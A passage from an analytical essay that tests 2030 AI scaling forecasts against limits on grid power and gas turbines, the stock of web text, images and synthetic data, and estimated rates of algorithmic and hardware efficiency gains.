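Stronger evidence comes from PJM, the largest American grid operator, which pays power stations in advance to be available at peak demand. Gallino, a professor at the Wharton School, writes that in December PJM failed for the first time to secure enough capacity, leaving it nearly 6.6 GW short of its reserve target for summer 2027. Data centres accounted for 94% of the projected growth in load. The shortfall reduces the safety margin but doesn't make blackouts certain, and forecasts of data-centre load can be inflated. Even so, the shortfall exceeds the 4 GW at the lower end of the range for a 2030 training run.

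Developers could avoid crowded grids by building beside remote wind and solar farms, but so far they mostly haven't. Only two of the 21 large AI sites being built in the United States are more than 65 km from a city of at least 100,000 people (Kauf, 2026, *Key questions on energy and AI*, presentation for the IEA).

### A hard limit, or a matter of price and delay?

Many analysts think that power will limit American AI first. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* says electricity constrains the country's computing capacity more than anything else does, but it assumes this without showing it. RAND's *Supply Chain, Energy, and AI Nexus* (2026) warns that more than half of North America faces a substantial risk of energy shortfalls within five to ten years. Epoch AI's 2024 study also found that power was the tightest resource, with 6 GW needed and 8 GW available.

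Patel disagrees. He accepts that grid connections are slow but argues that AI companies can afford almost any alternative. An efficient gas plant costs about $1,500 per kilowatt, and he thinks developers could pay $3,500. He estimates that doubling the price of power would raise the cost of running an H100 only from $1.40 to $1.50 an hour. The arithmetic supports his argument, because an H100 with its share of servers and cooling needs about 1.5 kilowatts. An extra $2,000 per kilowatt therefore adds about $3,000, or 7 cents an hour over five years.

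Waiting for a grid connection costs far more, because a gigawatt of AI computing rents for $10 billion to $13 billion a year, according to figures in the same interview. On-site gas plants need spare units to cover breakdowns and changes in load, and the IEA estimates that developers have to build 30% to 70% more capacity than the load requires. At $3,500 per kilowatt and 70% extra capacity, a plant would cost about $6 billion per gigawatt of load before fuel, or roughly half a year's rent. A developer who would otherwise wait several years for the grid therefore has a strong reason to build one.

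But more spending doesn't immediately produce more turbines. Orders for gas turbines rose 70% in 2025. Patel's interviewer, citing SemiAnalysis, put the output of the three main manufacturers at about 60 GW a year. The 180 GW of gas plants planned for American data centres would take all of that output for three years. *The Hidden Supply Chain Risk in AI* (Bazilian, Matisek and Amoah, 2026) adds that the United States relies on China for yttrium, a metal used in heat-resistant coatings for turbine blades.

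Smaller machines are easier to get. Patel lists converted aircraft engines, ship engines, diesel-type engines, fuel cells, and solar panels with batteries, and expects each type to supply tens of gigawatts. Ostrovsky reports that SpaceXAI used gas turbines to bring a 140 MW data centre into operation in 122 days. That is fast, but a 10 GW run would need about 70 projects of that size.

On-site power has also made less progress than the plans suggest. Kauf counts 47 GW of on-site gas projects for American data centres. Using satellite images, the IEA found that developers had begun clearing land or building on only about a fifth of the projects. It expects 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas to serve data centres worldwide by 2030, while Patel expects about half of new capacity to be on site by then. The IEA also doubts that building on-site gas is always faster than waiting for a grid connection.

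Workers may also be harder to find than money. About 5,000 people worked on a 1.2 GW data centre in Abilene, Texas. At that ratio, building 100 GW at once would take more than 400,000 workers. The United States has about 800,000 electricians. Patel calls labour a very large constraint, but expects factories to assemble more of each data centre in advance.

The cheapest new supply may come from using less power when demand peaks. In the imaginary region above, the shortage disappears if the data centre halves its load on the hottest afternoon. Ostrovsky cites an estimate that American data centres could free 76 GW of grid capacity by cutting their annual use by 0.25% at peak times. That equals switching off for 22 hours a year or running at half power for 44. Patel suggests that batteries and rarely used power stations could free about 200 GW, a fifth of the grid, but that figure includes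 equipment someone would have to build.

Rules and contracts are the main obstacle to flexible use, because data centres would lose very little computing. The IEA recommends that grid operators offer faster connections to data centres that agree to cut their use when the grid is short of power. Neither Patel nor Ostrovsky thinks such arrangements are easy. A forecaster should count the 76 GW only as potential supply until operators have signed contracts for it.

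Memory suppliers are sold out, which suggests that chips are at least as scarce as power. If power were already the main limit, finished chips would pile up and their makers would struggle to sell more. Rents for AI chips are rising, but a shortage of either chips or power could explain this, since both make chips that are already installed and powered more valuable. Energy Central reports EPRI's view that the American grid can support the growth in data centres but may have to expand faster than usual. For growth at the IEA's pace, the evidence suggests that power constraints will mainly mean higher prices and delays, with serious shortages in some regions.

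If growth were 2.5-fold a year, AI would need about 490 GW of additional capacity between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030. If data centres took every large gas turbine the three main manufacturers made in those four years, the turbines would support 140 to 185 GW, after allowing for spare units. Flexible use could add 76 GW. Supplying the remaining 230 GW or more would take over 900 GW of solar panels, plus batteries. The world is expected to add almost 4,800 GW of renewable capacity between 2026 and 2031, so AI would need about a fifth of that as well as all the turbines. The limited supply of EUV tools would probably stop this growth by about 2029, so a forecast that depends on it fails the checks on both chips and power.

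## Is there enough training data, and can it be renewed?

The training run forecast for 2030 needs about 800 trillion tokens, more than the text of the public web can supply. But people write more every year, and developers can also train on images, recordings and AI-generated text. Whether there is enough data therefore depends mainly on what counts as usable.

*Will we run out of data?*, by Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI (2022), projected that developers would use up high-quality text in about 2024. A revision of the paper by Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) moved the date to 2028.

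### Counting the text

Many developers start from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. Educating Silicon's *How much LLM training data is there, in the limit?* (2024) estimates that the archive holds at least 100 trillion tokens of raw text, much of it junk and duplicates. Common Crawl misses PDFs and anything behind a login, so search engines cover more of the web.

Villalobos and colleagues estimated the size of Google's index by measuring what share of pages in a large web sample contain each of 100 words, then looking up how many pages Google reports for each word. For example, if a word appears on one page in a thousand and Google reports 250 million pages containing it, the index has about 250 billion pages. Their median estimate was also 250 billion, with a 95% interval of 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. Common Crawl, by comparison, has 75 billion distinct addresses.

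Epoch AI's estimate of 500 trillion tokens for the indexed web implies about 2,000 tokens per page. The estimate depends as much on this average as on the number of pages, and the average depends on how much of each page is kept. In a sample of 1,000 pages from RefinedWeb, a dataset of filtered web text, the average was about 640 tokens. At that length, the whole index would hold only 160 trillion tokens. Google's page counts are also rough, since its API reports about twice as many pages as its search page does for the same words.

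To project growth in the stock of text, the team multiplied the world's population by the share of people online and by the amount each internet user writes. They took population from United Nations projections, fitted an S-shaped curve to the share online, and assumed that the amount per user stays constant. When they tested this model on Reddit posts, it matched the recent slowdown better than an exponential curve or a simple S-curve did. Under the model, the world's stock of text grows about 7% a year, and more slowly later.

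Even 7% may be too high for public text. The size of Google's index has fluctuated over the past decade without a clear upward trend, possibly because old pages disappear almost as fast as new ones appear. Most studies find that 2% to 16% of links break each year. The web adds new text, but far too slowly to keep up with demand. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) cites Common Crawl's statistics to argue that web data grows roughly linearly while training compute grows exponentially.

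Much of the text is also unsuitable for training. FineWeb, another filtered dataset, excludes about 85% of its original tokens. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the effective stock in 2024 was 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, after adjusting for unsuitable text and for training on the same text more than once.

### From tokens to compute

The largest known training datasets in 2024 had about 15 trillion tokens. The indexed web's 500 trillion is roughly 30 times as much. A developer who uses 30 times more text should also use a model with 30 times more parameters, and compute is proportional to the product of the two:

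30 × 30 = 900 times more compute

Epoch AI calculated that this would allow a training run of up to 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Developers would reach that size in about five years if compute grows fourfold a year, or in a little over four years if it grows fivefold.

Because compute grows with the square of the amount of training text, when compute grows fivefold a year, the need for text grows by the square root of five, or about 2.2-fold. Doubling the usable stock would therefore make it last only about ten months longer.

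These figures are for dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. A sparse model uses only some of them, so it needs less compute per token. Epoch AI thinks typical sparse models could use up the text with a tenth of the compute or less, which would lower the limit from 8 × 10²⁸ to under 10²⁸ FLOP. Epoch AI left this out of its estimate because the best amount of training text for sparse models is poorly understood.

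### When demand catches up

Villalobos and colleagues projected demand in two ways and weighted them equally. One extends the past growth of datasets. The other starts from a forecast of training compute, whose growth slows in later years, and calculates the best dataset size for each year's largest run. Demand reaches the stock in 2028 in their median projection, with an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032.

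By 2028 the effective stock would be about 400 trillion tokens, which is what 7% annual growth from 300 trillion gives. The largest run it could support is

0.3 × (400 × 10¹²)² ≈ 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP

or a quarter of the run forecast for 2030.

Training data runs out sooner if developers overtrain, which means using more than 20 tokens per parameter. A smaller model trained on more text costs less to run, so overtraining makes sense for a model with many users. Meta trained Llama 3 70B on 15 trillion tokens, or 214 per parameter, about ten times the usual ratio.

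If a developer trains on five times as many tokens per parameter and keeps compute the same, it needs √5 times as much text. That is one year's growth in demand, so demand reaches the stock of text in 2027 instead of 2028. Training on 100 times as many tokens per parameter requires ten times as much text and moves the date to 2025.

To estimate how far developers might overtrain, Villalobos and colleagues modelled a company that divides its computing between training and serving customers, and gains customers through better AI models and lower prices. If demand responds only weakly to price, the most profitable ratio is close to the usual 20 training tokens per parameter. If demand is more sensitive to price, it is about five times that. If demand responds strongly to both price and quality, it reaches 100 times the usual ratio for a training run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The team tried several values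 for these responses instead of measuring them, so the model shows why overtraining can be profitable but doesn't predict how much developers will do.

The 100-fold case looks implausible for the largest models. In that case Grok 4, which was trained with about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, would have needed about 400 trillion tokens, more than the effective stock in 2024.

### Why the date moved from 2024 to 2028

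In 2022 the team treated high-quality text as a separate and much smaller stock. They examined three well-known training datasets, in which about half the text came from the web and most of the rest from books, scientific papers, code and news. They estimated how much text the world's digitised books, papers and public code contain, and assumed that these would supply 30% to 50% of a high-quality dataset. This gave a total stock of 9 trillion words, or about 11 trillion tokens. The largest dataset already had 2 trillion words, and datasets were doubling in size every 16 months.

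Epoch AI's *Will we run out of ML data?* gives the resulting dates, with 90% intervals.

| Stock | If datasets follow their past growth | If datasets follow compute |
|---|---|---|
| High-quality text | 2024 (2023–2025) | 2024 (2023–2025) |
| Low-quality text | 2032 (2028–2039) | 2040 (2034–2048) |
| Images | 2046 (2037–2062) | 2038 (2032–2049) |

Two findings from 2023 then raised the estimate of the high-quality stock. Penedo and colleagues showed that carefully filtered web text can produce better models than books and papers do, which raised the estimate fivefold. Muennighoff and colleagues showed that models can train on the same text several times with little loss, which raised it by a further factor of two to five. Together, these changes raise the estimate from 10 trillion tokens to between 100 and 250 trillion, not far from the new estimate of 300 trillion. In Semafor's *Is there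 enough text to feed the AI beast?*, Sevilla said the team had become "a bit more optimistic" because broader kinds of data might still be useful.

At the growth rate of 2022, a stock 30 times as large would have lasted another six and a half years. The date moved by only four years because demand was also growing faster. Going from 15 trillion tokens in 2024 to 300 trillion in 2028 requires 2.1-fold growth a year, compared with 1.7-fold in the earlier paper.

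Almost all of the increase in supply came from researchers learning to use existing web pages, which the team had counted as "low-quality text" in 2022. Better mining methods increase mineral reserves in the same way. Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, more than the team's estimate two years earlier of the entire stock of high-quality text.

### Datasets since 2024

Outsiders usually have to infer how much text the largest models were trained on from the compute used, because companies such as OpenAI and Google did not publish the amount for GPT-4 or Gemini Ultra. Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP corresponds to about 41 trillion tokens at 20 tokens per parameter. The estimate would be higher if the model was trained on more tokens per parameter, and lower if some of the compute was spent on reinforcement learning.

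This is close to the trend. In its 2025 report, Epoch AI found that the datasets of leading language models had grown 2.7-fold a year. At that rate, they would grow from 15 trillion tokens in spring 2024 to about 50 trillion in July 2025, when Grok 4 came out, and 300 trillion in spring 2027. If they instead grow 2.2-fold a year from Grok 4's 41 trillion, they would reach 400 trillion in spring 2028. So the evidence from 2025 fits the 2028 date, or a date about a year earlier.

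However, the trend may not hold. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes a pause in the growth of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of general text. It attributes the pause to a shortage of chips and to researchers having found more efficient ways to turn compute into performance. A pretraining run 100 times the size of GPT-4's would have taken 800,000 H100s running for months, more than OpenAI had. The run would have needed only about 80 trillion tokens, well below the supply of text, so it was limited by chips.

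### Text that exists but is off limits

Website owners can block AI companies' crawlers or write terms of service that forbid the use of their text. *The AI revolution is running out of data. What can researchers do?* (Jones, 2024) reports that Longpre and colleagues found a sharp increase in such blocking among the best and most-used web content in three large training datasets. Restrictions had previously covered less than 3% of the tokens in that content.

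If widespread blocking made a third of the effective stock unavailable, the crossing would come only about six months earlier. The largest training run the text could support would shrink to 44% of its former size, because the compute a run needs grows with the square of the amount of text.

Copyright could also reduce the stock, depending on whether courts treat training as fair use. Epoch AI doubted in 2024 that copyright restrictions would remove much text. Individual authors would struggle to prove that a company had trained on their work, and large publishers can sell licences, as The Atlantic, Time and Vox Media have done with OpenAI. But it expected the restrictions to fall mostly on books and reputable news. These are among the best text available, so a count of tokens would not capture most of the loss.

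Licences also mean that the check can't assume all competitors have the same stock of data. Public text is open to all of them, but a licence covers only the company that signs it, so that company may have a larger stock than its rivals. Interconnects' *We aren’t running out of training data* argues that open data is running out, but that the biggest laboratories can make their own. A forecast about leading laboratories might therefore pass the data check when the same forecast for an open project would fail it.

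### Reading the same text again

Repetition is the cheapest way to extend the stock. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) explains the usual formula for it, in which each repeat is worth less than the one before. If U is the number of distinct tokens and R is the number of repeats after the first pass, the text is worth

effective tokens = U × [1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))]

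The constant R*, which researchers fit to the results of training runs, determines how quickly repeated text loses its value. If R* is 15, five passes over the same text are about as useful as one pass over 4.5 times as much unique text. Twenty passes are equivalent to about 12 times as much, and no number of passes is equivalent to more than 16 times as much.

Too many passes over the same text make a model worse, although according to this formula another pass always helps a little. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports an experiment with models of 300 million parameters and only 200 million tokens of text. Repeating the text improved the models at first, but after enough passes they overfitted, meaning they learned the details of their training text at the expense of performance on new text. Muennighoff and colleagues had seen this too, and left most of the overfitted runs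 out when they fitted their formula, so it is reliable only up to the point where overfitting starts.

The experiment does not show where that point lies for a frontier model. Its models had 30 times as many parameters as is usual for that amount of text, which makes overfitting more likely, and its dataset was less than a millionth the size of the effective stock. Developers typically train models on the same data one to four times, so the five passes in Epoch AI's estimate go only slightly beyond normal practice, but the ten passes at the top of its range are a bigger assumption.

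More recent work examines how developers can use extra compute when text is scarce. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) lists three options: more passes over the data, a larger model, or different regularisation, a set of techniques that discourage overfitting. Bryant (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, proposes a formula that allows for overfitting and counts distinct tokens separately from total tokens. He tested it on four types of neural network and on five published sets of language-model results. Under this formula, the usual balance between model and dataset size is best when data is free, but smaller datasets and more passes become better as data gets more expensive. Because developers can adjust gradually in this way, the crossing date marks rising costs more than a sudden stop.

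A larger model can also get more out of the same text, up to a point. In the standard scaling law, a model's error is

error = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens, and the other letters are constants. Adding parameters shrinks only the middle term. With the dataset fixed at 300 trillion tokens, Villalobos and colleagues calculated that larger models could bring as much improvement as a 100-fold increase in compute with unlimited text. Getting it would take 100 to 1,000 times more compute. They expected this to sustain progress for another three to six years, at a falling rate, before the last term stopped it.

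### Images, video and sound

To add images and video to the stock, forecasters have to decide how many text tokens an image is worth. One estimate is that an image carries at least as much information as three text tokens, while image models often use hundreds of tokens per image. Villalobos and colleagues chose 30, between these figures. Epoch AI used 22 in its August 2024 study. It started from a method that stores an image in 32 tokens and reduced the number because those tokens come from a smaller vocabulary than text tokens.

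The internet has about 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video. Counting a second of video as one image gives

20 trillion × 22 = 440 trillion tokens

which Epoch AI rounded to 400 trillion. But it considered anything from 2 to 290 tokens per image possible, and that range gives 40 trillion to 5,800 trillion. The low end would barely add to the text, while the high end would be more than ten times as large.

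The amount of video is also uncertain. Both estimates use YouTube's share of internet traffic, which is about 7%. The June 2024 paper assumes that other sites hold video in proportion to their traffic, so it divides YouTube's stock by 7% and gets a total 14 times as large. The August study concludes from the same share that the total is probably not much larger than YouTube's stock. The June paper also seems to miscalculate YouTube's stock. It gives 100 trillion tokens, but a trillion seconds of uploads a year for ten years, at 30 tokens a second, comes to 300 trillion.

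If most of what a language model can learn from a video is in the speech, the total is much smaller. People speak at most four or five tokens a second, so 10 trillion seconds of video would contain less than 50 trillion tokens of speech. Epoch AI estimates that podcasts, music and other audio add 50 to 100 trillion tokens, but that counts tokens of sound, not of transcribed words. All indexed podcasts together last about 350 billion seconds, and their transcripts would contain about a trillion tokens.

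Epoch AI's central estimate in 2024 was that images, video and audio could triple the data available. By 2025 it thought they might increase the stock tenfold or more. Both estimates depend on an assumed number of tokens per image. A tenfold increase would require a dataset that was 90% images, video and audio, whereas images now make up 10% to 40% of the training data for models that handle both text and images. At 40%, 300 trillion tokens of text would be combined with 200 trillion tokens of images, for a total of 500 trillion.

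Such a dataset would help language skills only if what a model learns from images carries over to text. In 2023, Aghajanyan and colleagues found some benefit from training models on even mixtures of text and other data. This finding gives some support for adding images in moderation, but it is weak evidence about datasets in which text is a small minority.

### Private messages and paid writers

Private text could be more useful than images because it needs no conversion. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social media platforms together hold around a quadrillion tokens, and that messaging apps hold about as many. With the indexed web, the total could reach 3 quadrillion, enough to postpone the crossing by about a year and a half. But using private messages would violate users' privacy and probably lead to lawsuits. The text is also split among rival companies, and much of it is likely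 to be of lower quality than ordinary web pages.

Companies could also pay people to write. If 10 million people typed 40 words a minute for eight hours every day, they would produce 70 trillion words in a year, or 88 trillion tokens, for hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. The team considered this uneconomical, but developers could train on the new text five times. That would make it equivalent to 440 trillion tokens, and adding it would more than double the effective stock. However, hardly anyone can compose useful text at 40 words a minute all day. Paid writing makes more sense for small amounts of specialist material.

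The table shows how far each change would move the crossing if demand for text grows 2.2-fold a year.

| Change | Usable stock | Crossing date |
|---|---|---|
| A third of the text becomes unavailable | × 0.67 | 6 months earlier |
| Developers make ten passes instead of five, with no loss of value | × 2 | 10 months later |
| Ten million people write for a year | × 2.5 | 13 months later |
| Images, video and audio triple the stock | × 3 | 16 months later |
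| Images, video and audio multiply it by ten | × 10 | 34 months later |

### Text written by AI models

AI models already write on a scale comparable to the web. OpenAI's models were producing about 100 billion words a day in early 2024, or 46 trillion tokens a year. But it is unclear whether a model can learn anything useful from text that a model wrote.

Shumailov and colleagues (2023) trained a series of models, each on the output of the one before. The text became more uniform and less realistic with each generation, which is known as model collapse. Rare content disappears first. Suppose one document in a million mentions a certain fact, and each model generates a million documents to train the next. Even if a model reproduces that frequency perfectly, there is a 37% chance that none of its documents mentions the fact, in which case no later model can learn it.

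Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) replied that collapse happens because each generation's text replaces the previous one's. If developers add synthetic text to the human text instead, the documents containing the rare fact remain available to every later model. This is also closer to what developers do, since they have no reason to delete their copies of the web. After nine generations of synthetic text, each as large as the original human collection, a tenth of the total would still be human.

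The reply shows that synthetic text need not harm the models trained on it. But it extends the stock only if models also learn about as much from it as from new human text, and the evidence for that is mixed. Villalobos and colleagues cite studies in which models improved more slowly with additional synthetic data than with real data. Results are much better in mathematics, programming and games, where a program can check the output and discard mistakes. AlphaGeometry, a system for solving olympiad geometry problems, was trained entirely on synthetic data.

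### Why synthetic data costs compute

Generating good text takes computing, which turns a shortage of data into a need for more chips. Epoch AI worked through a case in which a developer uses an existing model with N parameters to write the training data for a new model with ten times the training compute. The new model has √10 times as many parameters. Training it takes

6 × √10 × N ≈ 19N operations per token

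A model normally needs about 2N operations to write a token. The existing model has to write better text than usual, so the developer lets it reason step by step, which uses ten times as much compute:

10 × 2N = 20N operations per token

Generating the data therefore takes about as much compute as training on it, which doubles the total. If all the data for the 2030 run were synthetic, the developer would need 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP, or 32 million H100e for six months. It could generate the data at many sites before training starts, so it would not need twice the power at once.

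The estimate relies on earlier work in which using ten times more compute to generate output improved its quality as much as using ten times more compute to train the model. It also assumes that the developer keeps everything the model generates. If only one token in ten is good enough, generation takes ten times as much compute as training. For AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind used about 100 times more compute on simulated games than on training the network. For most tasks, Epoch AI expects quality to stop improving after a 10- to 100-fold increase in the compute used for generation.

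### Problems with checkable answers

Reinforcement learning takes the use of model-written training data furthest. A developer gives a model a problem whose answer a program can check, such as writing code that must pass a set of tests. The model makes many attempts, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. People have to supply the problems and the checks, but the model writes nearly all the text.

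Epoch AI cites an estimate that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems to train its reasoning model R1, and that these led to trillions of generated tokens, or roughly 100,000 for each human-written one. When models can generate this much text from so few problems, good problems become scarcer than text, and Epoch AI expects hard, checkable ones in areas such as software engineering to become especially valuable.

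A model can learn from reinforcement learning only if some of its attempts succeed, so this training may not teach it abilities far from anything it can already do. Epoch AI mentions early evidence for such a limit from Yue and colleagues (2025), who compared reasoning training with training on the output of a larger model. Many tasks also have no simple way to check the answer. A second model can judge the answers, but it makes mistakes, and judging takes additional compute.

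For the 2030 forecast, the share of compute that goes to reinforcement learning matters more than the exact size of the web, because the rule of 20 tokens per parameter applies to pretraining. If the developer spent half of the 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP on reinforcement learning, pretraining would need about 580 trillion tokens instead of 800 trillion. If it spent three-quarters, pretraining would need about 400 trillion, which public human text alone could supply. The need for chips and power would not fall, because the total compute is the same. But the forecaster would have to show that reinforcement learning improves a model as much as the same compute spent on pretraining, since the past trend in capabilities came mostly from pretraining.

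## How do efficiency gains change the result?

A check that holds efficiency fixed exaggerates what a forecast requires. In its simplest form,

resource needed = forecast quantity ÷ efficiency

and three kinds of gain raise the efficiency. Chipmakers get more arithmetic from each watt and each dollar. Researchers find algorithms and training data that give the same result with less computing. Operators use the chips they already have more fully.

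Which gains count depends on how the forecaster states the forecast. Epoch AI's 2030 run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP needs the same number of H100e however good the algorithms are, because the forecast fixes the amount of arithmetic. Algorithms matter when the forecast is for a level of capability, or for effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since a chosen base year. The power needed for such a forecast is

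power = effective compute ÷ (algorithmic gain × operations per joule × length of run)

An algorithmic gain that is ten times too high therefore makes the power ten times too low.

### Better chips and busier chips

Analysts disagree least about gains in hardware efficiency. Epoch AI assumed in 2024 that chips would do 28% more work per watt each year, and has since found 40% for leading chips. Over six years, the higher rate increases the reduction in the 2030 training run's power from 24-fold to about 45-fold, so the run needs 3 GW instead of 6 GW.

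Computing per dollar has improved as well. A B300 at $43,000 costs about $17,000 per H100e, compared with some $25,000 for an H100.

Using chips more fully can raise output only so far. If a training run achieves 40% of its chips' peak rate, as Epoch AI assumes, perfect use would multiply the output by 2.5, and that gain could be made only once. Starting up the 4 million H100e that makers had sold but were not yet running at the end of 2025 would have added another quarter. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example. If the low-level code that runs on a chip is 50% efficient, engineers can at most double its speed, whereas other algorithms have improved by orders of magnitude. A forecaster can extend the trend in chip efficiency for a few years, but should treat utilisation as a one-off adjustment.

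### How fast do algorithms improve?

Algorithmic gains are larger than hardware gains and much less certain. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) give the best-known estimate, about threefold a year, in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected results from tests of how well more than 200 language models from 2012 to 2023 predicted standard collections of text. They fitted a scaling law to these results in which each parameter and each training token becomes more effective every year. The compute needed for a given score halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months, or gains of 1.8- to 5.3-fold a year.

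This estimate covers only pretraining, so it leaves out the reasoning training behind many recent improvements. It also assumes that all developers had equally good algorithms at any given time. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay by one of the paper's authors, states that this assumption is false, so the true rate could be substantially faster or slower than the estimate.

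Researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind later used a broader measure of capability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale. Among models that shared a training recipe, multiplying the compute by e (about 2.7) raised the score by an average of 0.168. After allowing for compute, the scores of leading models still rose by 0.297 a year. To get the same improvement from compute alone, a developer would have needed

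e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

times as much of it each year. But the 0.168 comes from only three families of Meta's Llama models. The Llama 2 family on its own gives a rate of 4-fold a year and the Llama 3.1 family gives 20-fold. Scores in the Llama 3.1 family rose less with compute, so the method credits more of the industry's progress to algorithms. With the statistical uncertainty included, the range is 1- to 50-fold.

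The fastest of the main estimates, 16- to 60-fold a year, comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI. For each of a series of scores on an index of benchmarks, the researcher estimated how quickly the smallest amount of training compute used to reach that score had fallen since 2023. The median rate was 16-fold a year and a weighted average was about 60-fold. In the full version of the post, the rates for single scores range from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year, because some of the trend lines are based on only a few models.

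Matching an existing model is easier than building the first model to reach that level, because developers can train a smaller model on the existing one's output, which is called distillation. In an example from Epoch AI's essay, DistilBERT kept 97% of the capabilities of an earlier model, BERT, for 3% of the training compute, but someone had to train BERT first. A catch-up rate measures how soon a competitor could match today's best model with less compute, so it will usually overstate how much compute a developer can save when building the next record model.

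A critic of the MIRI estimate added that newer models may be tuned to the benchmarks, and that reasoning models use more compute when they answer, which a count of training compute leaves out. The critic still predicted that the training compute needed for one level of performance would fall roughly 13-fold over the following year. After weighing other evidence, the MIRI researcher expected a 20-fold fall, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

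In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) reconstructed the efficiency gains of 2012 to 2023 from experiments on individual innovations and could account for 2.1-fold a year. The best guess in Epoch AI's essay is 10-fold for all training, including post-training, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50.

Agreement between estimates can be misleading too. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares three rates of 3- to 4-fold a year that seem to confirm one another, but one comes from the falling price of using models. That rate is useful for forecasting how many AI agents the world can run, but lower prices for using models do not reduce the compute needed for a training run.

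### One forecast under different rates

Suppose a forecast requires 1,000 times as much effective compute in four years. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, it contributes a factor of 3⁴ = 81, so developers need about 12 times as much physical compute. If it grows sixfold each year, it contributes a factor of 6⁴ = 1,296, and the forecast would come true even if the largest runs used only about 0.8 times as much physical compute as at the start.

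| Algorithmic gain per year | Basis | Physical compute needed after four years |
|---|---|---|
| None | Low end of the range in Ho and colleagues (2025) | 1,000 times |
| 2.1-fold | Gundlach and colleagues | 51 times |
| 3-fold | Ho and colleagues (2024) | 12 times |
| 6-fold | Central estimate in Ho and colleagues (2025) | 0.8 times |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI's best guess | 0.1 times |
| 16-fold | Median catch-up rate from MIRI | 0.02 times |
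| 50-fold | High end of the range in Ho and colleagues (2025) | 0.0002 times |

If the world's stock of AI chips keeps growing 2.5-fold a year and the largest run keeps the same share of it, that run's physical compute will grow 39-fold in four years. The forecast then fails if efficiency improves 2.1-fold a year and passes if it improves threefold, although both rates describe roughly the same past period.

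A developer could also give its largest run a bigger share of the world's chips. If the share rose from 2.5% to 26%, the run's compute could grow about 400-fold, and the forecast would pass at any algorithmic gain above 1.25-fold a year.

The result therefore depends far more on which rate is chosen from the 1- to 50-fold range than on the number of chips. Over four years, that range makes the physical requirement uncertain by a factor of six million, while the world's stock of chips is probably uncertain by much less than a factor of two. If forecasters may choose any rate in the range, the check can't rule out even a millionfold increase in effective compute in four years, which at the 50-fold rate would need fewer chips than at the start.

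It is more informative to calculate the algorithmic rate at which the forecast just passes than to assume one. In this example, that rate is 2.25-fold a year if the run's share of the chips stays constant. A reader can compare it with the evidence and see how much the forecast depends on algorithmic progress. The forecaster should also choose in advance between a frontier rate, for forecasts of the first model to reach some capability, and a catch-up rate, for forecasts of when a small company could copy that model.

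### Counting the same gain twice

Effective compute already includes algorithmic gains. If physical compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold a year, or about 50,000-fold in four years. Algorithms improve 81-fold over the same period, so dividing by 81 gives the physical requirement, a 625-fold increase. A forecaster who divides the 625 by 81 again counts the algorithmic gains twice and wrongly concludes that developers need less than eight times as much physical compute.

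Counting chips in H100e already accounts for improvements in chip performance. The stock grows 2.5-fold a year partly because each new chip counts for more than an old one. Multiplying that growth by another 1.4 a year for better chips would count the improvement twice and overstate the supply almost fourfold after four years. However, converting H100e into gigawatts does require an adjustment for gains in performance per watt.

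According to Epoch AI's essay, when a small model is distilled from a larger one, estimates of its training compute usually leave out the larger model that produced its training data. Part of the measured efficiency gain therefore comes from compute that wasn't counted. A check that assumes fast algorithmic progress should add this compute back. For synthetic data, it could be as large as the training run itself.

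Gains from better data can also be mistaken for gains from better algorithms. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) describes a small experiment that separated the two, using model designs from GPT-2 to OLMo-2 and datasets from 2019 to 2025. It attributes most of the gain to data, but cautions against the simplest reading of that result. Newer datasets draw on far more of the web and are filtered much more strictly. Strict filtering saves compute but discards text, so a forecaster who counts this saving must use the smaller, filtered stock when checking whether there is enough text.

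### Cheaper computing and more of it

An efficiency gain reduces total use only if people don't increase their use enough to cancel the saving. If each task takes half the energy and people run twice as many tasks, energy use stays the same. If they run three times as many, it rises by half. Economists call the extra use caused by lower costs "rebound".

Between 2010 and 2018, efficiency gains in data centres nearly offset the growth in computing. Masanet and Lei (2020) report in *How much energy do data centers really use?* that the number of compute instances, a measure of the applications running on servers, rose more than sixfold. Internet traffic rose more than tenfold and storage capacity 25-fold, while energy use rose by only about 6%, to 205 TWh. Energy per instance must therefore have fallen by more than 80%, or about a fifth each year.

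The result came from *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates* (2020), a study Masanet and Lei wrote with three colleagues. It counted installed equipment and its energy use. Other analysts had scaled up old estimates in line with traffic or investment, and some concluded that energy use had doubled. They had included growth in demand but missed most of the efficiency gains. Masanet and Lei name three: better servers and storage drives, software that lets several applications share one server, and a move to large data centres with efficient cooling.

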